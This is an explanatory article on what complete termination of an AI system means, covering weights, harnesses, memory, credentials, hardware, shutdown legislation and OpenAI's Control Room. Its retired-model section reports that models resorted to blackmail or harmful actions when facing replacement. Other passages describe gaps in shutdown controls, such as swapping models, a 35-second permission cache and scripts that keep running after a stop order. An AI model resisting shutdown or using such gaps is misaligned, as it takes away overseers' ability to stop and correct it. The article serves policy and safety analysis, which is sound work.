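# Deleting an AI's Code or Destroying Its Hardware: What Counts as Complete Termination

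## The parts of an AI system and where they are stored

Terminating an AI system means ending its operation and removing whatever would allow someone to start it again. An operator can switch a system off, cut its network connections, delete its files or destroy the machines that hold them, and each leaves something different behind. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill would require the developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. The effect of halting or deleting a system depends on what its parts are and where each is stored.

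The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, distinguishes a model from a system. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, so that people can use them. A chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it is one component.

Some of these parts are stored in volatile memory, such as a computer's main memory, which holds data only while it has power. Others are in non-volatile storage, such as a hard disk, solid-state drive or tape, which keeps data when the power is off.

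### A short program and a large file of numbers

The code of a language model is fairly short, though people who talk of deleting an AI's "code" often picture a long program in which engineers wrote down what the system should do. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) contains everything needed to train and run a small GPT (the type of model behind ChatGPT) in 200 lines of Python, and he wrote that whatever larger systems add "is just efficiency".

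That program is meant for teaching, while his earlier nanochat is closer to a product. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that nanochat's code covers training, running and a web page for chatting in around 8,000 lines. The resulting model has about 561 million parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, they would take up about 1.1 gigabytes, while 8,000 lines of text take up a few hundred kilobytes. By this rough estimate, the parameters need several thousand times as much storage as the code.

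The numbers are the weights, which a model learns in training and which determine what it does with an input. Training starts from values that produce noise and adjusts them, example by example, until the output becomes useful. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A model's knowledge of French or skill at writing software is stored in the weights, and nobody could find either by reading the 8,000 lines of code.

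Weights are ordinary files, kept in storage that survives a loss of power. They also tend to be stored in several places at once, even before anyone makes a backup. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists five environments in which RAND found that weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's own premises. Copying a weight file leaves the original unchanged, so a skilled thief can take the weights without anyone noticing, as SecurityWeek points out. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

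Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Inference software reads the weights, carries out the arithmetic and returns text. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) names vLLM and SGLang as two widely adopted examples. Either can run many different models because the numbers specific to each model are in its weight file. The software is stored as files on disk, often inside a container, a bundle of programs and settings that a server can start as a unit. A power cut stops the running program but leaves those files in place.

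### The harness, its memory and its keys

A model on its own turns one input into one output and keeps nothing between calls. Developers make it into an agent by adding a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness. Other writers call the harness a scaffold, and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent.

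The core of a harness is a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model outputs a request to open a certain file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. This time the model may output a change to line 40 and a request to run the tests. The cycle continues until the task is done or the harness reaches a limit. The model never opens or edits the file directly, because every action on the outside world passes through the harness (*SkVM*, 2026).

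Changing the harness can change results a good deal, even when the weights stay the same. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a coding test, SWE-Bench Mobile, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with the OpenCode harness and 12% with the Cursor harness. The test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one with OpenCode and six with Cursor, which is too few to put much trust in the sixfold ratio.

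A harness can also work with more than one model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists the choice of model among the harness's settings, along with others such as output limits. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained this to USA Today in September 2026 by comparing it to a stage play, in which the models are the actors and the harness is the stage, the script and the audience. Just as an understudy can replace an actor, a harness that loses its connection to OpenAI's model can call Anthropic's, a privately hosted one, or one from abroad. Developers do swap models this way. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes running the same harness on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.5.

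Nguyen's estimate that a harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code fits the bare loop, but hardly the products that developers use, which may add file systems, browsers, logging and the means to start further agents. He also said that a model without a harness has no memory or personality. He is right about memory, but personality is less clear, since training shapes behaviour as well as skill. For example, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in, and its engineers changed the harness to compensate for this habit, which had come with the model.

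The harness often runs on a different machine from the model, for instance on a user's laptop or a rented server, and reaches the model over the internet. Its code is stored in one or a few files on that machine's disk. If the machine loses power, the harness's loop stops, but its code remains on the disk.

What an agent has done and learned so far sits in several places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory that a harness maintains:

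- Short-term memory is the context window, the text that the model can take into account in one call. While the model works on it, it sits in volatile memory.
- Working memory is a scratchpad for notes and intermediate results. It may be a file on disk or only part of the running program.
- Long-term memory is a database, often a vector store, which retrieves passages by similarity of meaning. It normally sits on disk.

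Whether a half-finished task survives a power cut depends on how the developer built the harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes two designs. In the older one, the agent runs inside a single container, and the run is lost if the container fails. In the newer one, the harness runs apart from the container that executes code, and a session log records every model call, tool use and result. Engineers can reconstruct the whole run from that log at any point. The agent's task files, such as drafts, downloads and scripts, survive if they were saved to persistent storage.

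An agent also needs credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems. A copy that the harness can use is stored in a settings file or a separate store, and the service that accepts the credential keeps a record of it. In its newer design, Anthropic keeps the copy away from the container where the agent's code runs. Both the copy and the record are normally in lasting memory. A power cut on the agent's side does not affect the service's record, so the service will go on accepting the key until it expires or someone revokes it. In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advised firms to give each agent workload its own identity so that they can limit or revoke its access separately.

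### Accelerators, storage, power and network

Large models need more arithmetic than an ordinary processor can do in reasonable time, so they run on accelerators, which are processors built for this kind of work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but there are others, such as Google's tensor processing units. An accelerator has its own fast memory, and the weights have to be in that memory, or stream into it, before the chip can use them. This memory is volatile, so a power cut erases the weights in it but leaves the accelerator undamaged and able to load the same model or any other that fits.

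The number of accelerators a model needs depends first on the size of its weights, which is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. Yuan and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-405B takes up more storage than DeepSeek-R1 because it uses 16-bit weights, while DeepSeek-R1 uses 8-bit weights. Llama has fewer parameters, 405 billion against 671 billion, but at two bytes each they take up about 810 gigabytes, compared with about 671 gigabytes for DeepSeek-R1.

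For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits (1 byte) each takes up about 1 terabyte. The file fits on a single large disk, but holding the weights alone in memory requires at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). At 4 bits per parameter, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and the minimum falls to 7.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80 GB accelerators needed for the weights alone |
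|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 1 terabyte | 13 |
| 4 | about 500 gigabytes | 7 |

The example is hypothetical, and its figures are minimums. A working system also needs memory for the text in progress, intermediate results and the software itself. Storing weights at 4 bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Accelerators commonly come in servers of eight, like the one Karpathy suggests renting for nanochat, so a system that needs 13 would in practice use two servers, with 16 chips in total.

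The lasting copies are in storage, which may be a drive inside the same server as the accelerators, a shared system elsewhere in the building, or a cloud company's storage service. Cloud storage is common enough that *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of cloud systems, reports one method's loading speed as up to 49 times that of loading from S3, Amazon's storage service. The machine that runs a model can therefore be far from the machine that stores it, and cutting power to the first does not affect the second. Even after a file is deleted from storage, its data can remain.

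Electricity stores nothing itself, but volatile memory loses its contents when the chip loses power. A failure of the public grid does not necessarily cause this, because large data centres have backup systems that save workloads in an outage, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). The infrastructure behind a major AI service also extends over many sites.

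The network connects the harness to the model, storage to the server, and accelerators to one another when a model is too big for a single chip. It stores very little beyond the settings of its own equipment. If a cable fails, the messages in transit are lost, but the files at both ends remain.

### One request, from disk to output

A question sent to a model that no server has in memory triggers what engineers call a cold start. Yuan and colleagues timed this process on current inference software and divided it into three stages.

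First, the server starts the inference software and prepares the accelerators. Next, it reads the weights from disk into its main memory and copies them into the accelerators' memory. Finally, it reserves space for the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text in progress, and compiles the arithmetic for the accelerators. For one model of 30 billion parameters under vLLM, the three stages took 26, 58 and 23 seconds. Startup took around 50 seconds in total for models under 10 billion parameters and around 300 seconds for those over 400 billion.

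The software then splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The accelerators combine those numbers with the weights to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In the same tests, the first token of an answer took between 0.08 and 0.81 seconds with the model already loaded. This process only reads the weights, so the file on the disk does not change.

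The model now loaded in the accelerators is a running instance, which means one copy of a model that is in memory and able to produce output. It contains the same learned numbers as the file, though sometimes in a rearranged or compressed form. A provider with heavy traffic starts many instances from one stored set of weights. Ten instances of the terabyte example would put ten sets of weights in accelerator memory, on at least 130 chips, in addition to the stored file.

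Loading also leaves copies of the weights in main memory, because the operating system tends to keep recently read files there in case a program needs them again. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) had to clear that memory between runs to make the server read the weights from disk. Clearing it changed the total start-up time by only about 4%, partly because loading took just 7 to 10% of the start-up in those measurements. Yuan and colleagues measured a much larger share, 58 seconds out of 107, but their middle stage may include more than the transfer, and their hardware was different.

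Some designs keep such copies on purpose, to save time. The method in *Tangram* (2025) leaves a model's weights in accelerator memory after the system has released the instance that used them, so the next request can skip the transfer. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), two test servers share a pool of memory that holds weights for both. An accelerator reads from that pool at about 22.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 4.9 from the servers' disks. A model's weights can therefore remain in volatile memory on a server that looks idle, even when no instance of the model is running.

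A power cut to the machines clears these copies from the accelerators, main memory and the shared pool, but leaves the file on disk. Yuan and colleagues list the crash of an active instance among the ordinary occasions for a cold start, in which the operator runs the same stages again from the same file. At the disk speed just given, reading the terabyte example from a single drive would take just under three and a half minutes.

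## What has to be gone before a system counts as terminated

Few people would call a model terminated if someone could load it again from disk within minutes of a power cut. How much more would have to be deleted or destroyed is less obvious, and the public debate has not settled it. Most people now use the phrase "kill switch", which covers almost any way of interrupting an AI agent. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that interrupting an agent in a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug or blocking internet access. The newspaper added that doing so on a global scale might involve shutting down the internet.

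A definition that works at both scales must specify which object has to be gone, from which places, and how much effort it would take to restore it.

### Object, place and effort

The smallest thing that can be terminated is a run, a single execution of a task, such as one attempt to repair a faulty program. It ends when the harness exits its loop. An agent may carry out hundreds of runs over several months with the same memory and credentials. A model can serve thousands of agents at the same time from one set of weights. People can also make derivatives of a model by training it further, compressing it, or training another model to imitate its outputs.

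Terminating one part of an AI system does not necessarily terminate the others. A company can delete an agent's memory and revoke its keys while the model continues to serve other customers. It can also delete a model while the agent continues to run on a different one. An announcement that "the AI" is gone is therefore not very informative unless it specifies what was terminated.

An AI may have to be gone from one machine, one company's systems or the whole world. A technician can confirm that it is gone from a machine, and a company can confirm that it is gone from everything the company owns or rents, if its records include the backups, the test servers and the researchers' laptops. Nobody keeps such records for the whole world, so nobody can use records to confirm that the AI is gone everywhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point made a similar point about AI in general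 in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said, since AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres.

Effort, the least familiar of the three, ranges from typing a command that resumes a paused program to training the model again from the beginning. A rough calculation shows how much longer it takes to replace a lost model file than to read a surviving one. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. If a company has 10,000 accelerators that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With these assumptions, training the model again would take more than 100,000 times as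 long as reading the terabyte example from disk.

The easiest remaining way to restore a system determines how much effort restoring it takes. If engineers wipe nine copies so thoroughly that no laboratory could read them, but a tenth remains on a forgotten backup tape, restoring the model takes only the effort of finding and reading that tape.

A named system is completely terminated when, within a stated scope, no instance of it is running and no copy remains that could be restored with a stated level of effort. "We deleted the model" leaves most of this unspecified. A better claim would be, "We have erased this model and every fine-tuned version of it from all the storage we own or rent, and commercial data-recovery tools could not restore them." This claim may still be false, but an inspector would know what to look for.

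### What each act leaves behind

News reports often blur the terms for what operators can do to a system. Isolating a system means cutting its connections so that it cannot act on, or copy itself to, anything outside. Suspending it means pausing it with its current state intact. Stopping it ends the running instance. Erasing makes stored data unrecoverable with a stated level of effort, and destroying physically damages the hardware.

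| Act | What it leaves | What resuming would take |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating | Everything, perhaps including a running instance | Restoring the connections |
| Suspending | The weights, the software, the files and the state of the paused run | A command to continue |
| Stopping | The weights, the software, saved files and logs, but not unsaved work | Loading the model again, usually in seconds or minutes |
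| Erasing | The hardware, any copies elsewhere, and perhaps the training data and code | Finding another copy or training again |
| Destroying | Whatever was on other devices | New hardware, and another copy if the destroyed device held the weights |

The last two rows depend heavily on what the operator erases or destroys. Crushing a room full of accelerators may cost many millions of dollars and still leave the weight file intact in a storage system across the street. The owner could then run the model again on rented chips. Erasing the weight file, if no other copy exists, can do more to end the model than destroying every processor that ever ran it.

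Isolation comes first in the table because it ends nothing, but it may be the most urgent step when an agent is breaking into someone's network. Isolating, suspending and stopping are all forms of containment, which prevents a system from acting or spreading while parts of it survive. Eradication is the removal of every surviving copy afterwards. Containment is useful, but an operator who has only contained a system should not call it terminated.

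Many organisations have no tested way even to shut down an active agent in real time. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals that the software company Kiteworks published in July 2026, 79% lacked one, according to ITPro. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

### A retired model and a server without power

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model under this policy, customers can no longer call it, but the weights remain stored and engineers could load them again as they would any other model's. The model is therefore retired but not terminated, no matter how long ago its last conversation was.

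Anthropic gave several reasons for its promise not to delete retired models. Some users value a particular model, researchers may want to study old ones, and the company thinks it possible that models have interests of their own. It also cited safety, because some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. According to The Indian Express, one Anthropic study found that the company's top model at the time would resort to blackmail when its existence was threatened. A model may have less cause to resist retirement if it won't be deleted. How much the promise changes a model's behaviour is uncertain, but the argument is a reason to doubt that the most final act is always the safest. Deleting every retired model would remove files that a thief could steal, but it might also make the next model harder to retire.

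A server with its power off and its disk intact poses the same problem, though no promise is involved. One person could restore the model by pressing the power button and perhaps entering a password. If the police seize the server and lock it in an evidence room, restoring the model takes more effort, because someone would have to get past the lock or persuade an officer to open it, but the copy is still complete.

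For the definition to be useful, the stated effort has to cover people with lawful access, such as the owner and the owner's successors, since they are the most likely to turn the machine on again. If it covered only "anyone outside the building", the locked server would count as terminated, and that claim would be true but nearly worthless. The definition also has to distinguish a rule against restarting from an inability to restart. Court orders, company policies and locked doors don't make a restart impossible, because people can lift, change or break them.

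### An agent that changes its model

Thinh Nguyen's example of a harness that switches to another company's model is harder, because the agent stops using the first model. If nothing else was using that model, the operator could delete its weights and truthfully report that the model was gone, but the intrusion, fraud or other activity that prompted the shutdown would continue.

An agent whose model has been replaced may have different skills and habits, but it still has the same task, notes about what it has tried, and stolen or borrowed passwords. The owner of the network it has entered would notice little difference. For the purpose of ending harm, it makes sense to identify the agent by its task, notes and passwords, and to treat the model as a replaceable part.

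Nguyen concluded in USA Today that one has to shut down the entire harness to turn such an agent off. He is right about stopping the agent, but the harness code is often the easiest part to replace. For the agent to count as terminated, its notes, session log and credentials also have to be gone, because they are particular to this agent and would let somebody resume the task where it stopped. Nguyen added that a model without a harness cannot be rogue, but if the problem was a habit that came from training, the model itself has to be gone too.

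An agent is completely terminated when its loop has stopped, no recoverable copy of its memory or log remains, and every outside service has revoked the agent's credentials. Only those services can carry out the revocation.

If a server crashes during a run, Anthropic's newer design for agents allows the harness to rebuild the run on another machine from its session log. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asked a related question about what a user's conversation partner is. He argued against identifying it with a piece of hardware, since a provider may process successive messages in one conversation on different machines, and favoured something that follows the conversation itself. By the same reasoning, the rebuilt run is a continuation of the first rather than a new run, so an operator who wants to end a run for good has to deal with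 the log as well as the machine.

### Training again, and the model's descendants

Suppose a company erases every copy of a model's weights but keeps the training data and code. Nobody can recover the model, but the company could still train a new one, which would probably have much the same skills. The new weights would not match the old ones exactly, because training usually begins from random values, and small differences in the order of the examples or the arrangement of the chips affect the outcome.

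Whether deleting a model's weights but keeping its training data and code counts as termination depends on why the company wanted to remove the model. If the model had developed a fault by accident, a second training run might not reproduce it, and deleting the original weights is enough. If the concern was a dangerous skill, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, the same data and code will probably produce that skill again. In that case, the claim of termination should cover any model the company could make from these materials, which means deleting the data and code too. Otherwise, the claim should state that it holds only against someone who cannot afford to retrain.

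Checkpoints weaken such a claim further. These are copies of the partly trained weights, which developers save at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. In the example of the 290-day training run, a surviving checkpoint saved nine tenths of the way through would leave only 29 days of training to repeat. A checkpoint from near the end may be so close to the finished model that most users could not tell the two apart.

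Descendants also raise the question of identity, because a model very like the original may still be running after the original is gone. A fine-tuned model is made by training the parent's weights further, often changing them only slightly, so it keeps most of the parent's abilities. A distilled model learns from the parent's outputs and can acquire many of the same skills, even if it differs in size and design and shares none of the parent's weights.

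Fine-tuned and distilled versions don't count as the parent if the test is identical weights, but both may, to some degree, if the test is behaviour. No fact about the files decides between these tests, so whoever orders the termination has to say which descendants it includes. The reason for the order is again the best guide. The order should normally cover a fine-tuned version, since it keeps so much of the original and more training may bring back what the fine-tuning suppressed. It should cover a distilled version if that version has acquired the skill or tendency that caused the alarm. It probably need not cover a small model that learned nothing from a dangerous parent except how to summarise emails.

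### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

Legislators have had to choose among these possibilities when wording their bills. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to promptly enact a "full shutdown" before they began to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the covered models and covered derivatives under the developer's control. This is a fairly broad definition of what has to stop. Because it included training, a developer could not comply by switching off the finished model while training its replacement on another cluster.

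SB 1047 required only the ability to stop operation. A file on a disk does not operate, so a developer could carry out a full shutdown and still keep every copy of the weights. The word "full" described how many things had to stop, not how thoroughly each had to be erased.

There is a good argument for limiting the definition to copies the developer controls. A company can switch off its own servers but not a copy that a stranger has downloaded, and a law that required it to shut down such copies would amount to a ban on releasing weights. But the limit excludes the copies that are hardest to stop. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the bill counted theft, inadvertent release and escape of a model's weights as safety incidents. A developer could therefore have had to report an escaped copy without having any duty to shut it down.

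The bill also left a gap for fine-tuned models. According to Pillsbury, a fine-tuned model would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold it remained a derivative of the original, and the person who fine-tuned it was not a developer under the bill and had no duties. If a customer fine-tuned a covered model below that threshold and ran the result on its own servers, the original developer's full shutdown would not include that derivative, because the developer did not control it. The customer would have no obligation to be able to shut it down either. Distilled models were probably outside the definition of a derivative, since every derivative the bill described was a copy of a covered model, modified or not.

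A California State Assembly analysis says the bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. This would have helped if the developer refused to act, but only for models on large clusters, and it too would have left the stored files intact.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would stop, and what it would keep

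The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, gives more detail about stopping and states explicitly what must survive. It would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend access for particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. A company is covered if it offers covered technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Technology is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

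The bill defines nine terms, including "red-teaming" and "small business concern", but not "shut down". Courts usually presume that each item in a statutory list adds something to the others, so shutting down ought to mean more than stopping inference and ending access. It is unclear whether it also covers the supporting software, the agents that depend on the model, or training. It cannot easily include erasure, for a reason given below. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days of enactment, and these might define the term.

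The bill's treatment of versions is also unclear. The graduated responses that the department must consider include moving an operation that depends on the technology to a backup system or to "an earlier version of such technology". This makes sense for a hospital or a power company that cannot do without the service. But an earlier version may share many of the same weights and behaviours. An order to shut the technology down would seem to prohibit the fallback if the earlier version counts as the same technology, and might leave the dangerous behaviour in operation if it counts as a different one. A regulator would have to specify what must be shut down more exactly than the bill does.

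The emergency procedure would begin when the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The department could then order any of the four actions, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of its operation), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

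Having an inspector check the company's confirmation is better than trusting an announcement. The bill requires verification only that known servers have stopped running a known model, which is far easier than verifying that no copy exists anywhere. A system's unauthorised access to its own weights would count as a loss of control and so permit an order. However, the order would go to the company, and the bill does not require anyone to find copies that have left the company's possession.

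Some systems would fall outside it for other reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems a company offers to third parties, and only incidents that take place outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach is the incident most often cited in support of the bill, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so on a strict reading it might not have triggered the bill's emergency power.

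### Keeping the weights as evidence

An order can require that a model be both shut down and preserved, though the two requirements may seem to conflict. The bill's sponsors explain in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that forensic records let people learn from failures "instead of only hearing about them after the fact".

A log records what the system did on one occasion, but with the weights, investigators can load the model on an isolated machine, put it in the same situation a hundred times and count how often it repeats the behaviour. They can then change one detail, such as the wording of the task or the presence of a monitor, and see whether the count changes. They can also examine the model's internal calculations. None of this is possible once the weights are gone, so a company that wanted to hide the cause of a disaster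 would have a motive to erase them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, so courts may soon need this kind of evidence.

Preservation also protects the company against a mistaken order. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The shutdown would stay in force while the department considered the request. If the order had included erasure, winning the appeal would be of little use, because the company would have to spend months and over $100 million retraining the model.

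However, the package the bill requires is incomplete as evidence. The bill mentions weights and telemetry but not the harness, the agent's notes or the exact versions of its tools. Investigators who ran the weights in a different harness might fail to reproduce the agent's behaviour and draw the wrong conclusion.

Preserving a model means its termination is not final, because somebody can still restart, steal or leak it. The risk is greatest for the models that would prompt an order, since a system that has shown it can do $100 million of damage is a more attractive target than one that has not. The bill sets no end date for preservation, requires no erasure afterwards, and does not specify how many copies the company may keep or where.

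A legislature could reduce the risk and preserve the evidence by requiring the company to erase all but one copy of the model. The company would encrypt the remaining copy, keep it on a device with no network connection and split the key with a court, so that restarting the model would require both to agree. After the investigation and any appeals, a second order could require the company to erase the last copy. Shutdown and termination would then be separate decisions, made at different times and on different evidence. The main practical objection is that finding every other copy in a large company would be a large task, and investigators might destroy something relevant in the process.

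People already use "shut down" loosely for less drastic measures. Lieu's office says the Department of Commerce had to use an export law "to shut down" two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An export restriction limits who may receive a technology, so it can take a service away from its users without affecting the model file on the developer's disk.

### California's order of September 2026

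Newsom returned to the idea two years after his veto. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order setting up a group of experts to recommend changes to California law by 16 November. The ideas the group had to study included an emergency shutoff for the most powerful models, but the order did not require any company to build one.

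The resulting report, released in mid-November, recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state's power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Vermeer had told USA Today that a company has little incentive to shut off a data centre if it is not liable for the harm its agent does, because doing so also interrupts everyone else's work there. He also had doubts about state-ordered shutdowns, because an operator is better placed than an official to know quickly that a shutdown is necessary.

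California's recommendations go further than either bill on one point. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says they would require companies to test how a shutdown could fail, including the model resisting, outsiders gaining access to the controls, and the model copying its weights elsewhere. An independent evaluator would check the plan. A company would therefore have to consider copies beyond its control before an emergency, even if nobody could guarantee it would recover them.

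Tested and independently checked plans also partly answer a criticism made a few weeks earlier by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026). In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, they argued that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. The plans still only concern stopping a system, though, and the recommendations seem to rule out anything more final. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. Planning to rescind an order only makes sense if the model still exists afterwards.

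None of these measures was in force in early December 2026. SB 1047 was vetoed. The AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. Senator John Kennedy had planned a matching Senate bill, but prospects there looked poor after 16 September, when senators blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act.

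CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four California lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Newsom was planning another executive order so that state agencies could begin preparing before any of the bills passed. A new Legislature was to take office on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has said that he wants "real shutdown authority" in the law. Wiblin notes that a bill passed in 2027 by the ordinary route would not take effect until January 2028, unless two thirds of both houses vote for it as an urgency measure or the governor calls a special session.

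## Stopping and isolating a running system

Most shutdown laws proposed since 2024 would require a company to halt a system but let the company keep the files. An operator can halt a system by ending the running program, blocking its access to the model's output, cutting its network connections or cutting the power to its machines. All four methods leave the weights on disk, but they differ in speed and in how easily the system could start again.

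### Four ways to halt a system

Force-quitting a frozen application ends a process. The operating system stops executing the program and takes back its memory, usually within seconds. On a large cluster, the command goes through a scheduler, the software that decides which machine runs which job. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a guide for users of a Norwegian supercomputing service, lists the options for one software package. A user can cancel a job that hasn't started, stop a running job at once and recover its output files, or stop it at once and abandon them. The stop command also ends any subjobs and removes them from the queue. Ending subjobs matters for AI agents because an agent that can start other programs may have several running or waiting when the operator ends the agent's own process.

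To resume, someone loads the weights and starts the program again. This can also happen automatically, since data centres commonly run supervisor software that restarts any program that fails. If an operator ends a process but forgets the supervisor, a new copy may be running a moment later. Suspending a job is less drastic than ending it. In Altair's cluster software, a suspended job stays in memory but does not execute, so it can continue from where it paused.

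Refusing inference stops an agent because its harness needs output from the model for every new step. If the inference software rejects its requests, the harness stays in memory with its notes, open connections and any scripts it has already started. How quickly the agent stops depends on how often the inference software checks whether a request is allowed. The operator can resume the agent by allowing its requests again. The agent could also resume on its own if its harness can reach another company's model.

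An administrator who knows which machine to isolate can block its traffic in seconds with a firewall rule or by pulling a cable, but the program keeps running. If the cut separates the harness from the model, the agent stalls because it can't get inference. If both are on the same side, the agent can keep writing files and starting programs. Cutting the network also doesn't stop commands that have already reached someone else's server. The system regains contact if somebody restores the connection or the agent finds a route the administrator overlooked, such as a shared service that machines on both sides can still reach.

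Cutting the power stops a machine almost instantly and clears its volatile memory. It is the least selective method, because it also stops every other program on the machine, and the users of those programs lose any unsaved work. In a large data centre, the operator would have to switch off the backup power supplies as well. When the power returns, any service set to start automatically will load again.

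Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, warned in September 2025 that safety work in software "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware," according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. He said he was not claiming that the hardware could no longer be shut off, but he wanted AI clusters to have real-time kill switches in the hardware and instruments to detect abnormal behaviour.

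### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks its researchers' jobs and can stop them from receiving model output. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes its three parts. The workload is the job's own program, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The inference engine is the model running on GPUs. The Control Room service lists the jobs and controls which may continue to receive output. One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs.

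ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, and its program asks Control Room for an identifier. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. Whenever the program needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine along with the request.
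4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the model generates a response and the engine sends it back.
5. A person or a monitoring system orders Control Room to stop the job, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The next time an engine checks, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request. This applies on every engine and to every model.

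The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. The Indian Express quotes this as the maximum time between the instruction and the moment when "further progress is no longer possible". OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of permissions that it needs because of the volume of requests. An engine that received permission just before the stop order can presumably keep using it until it expires. An agent that calls its model every five seconds could take about seven more steps in 35 seconds, which is enough to delete a folder or upload a file. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

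Control Room does not end the job's own program. Suppose an agent has written a script that copies files to another server, and its harness has started the script. After a stop order, the agent cannot write a second script, but the first will keep running until it finishes or someone ends it. To stop the copying, an operator also has to end that process or cut the network.

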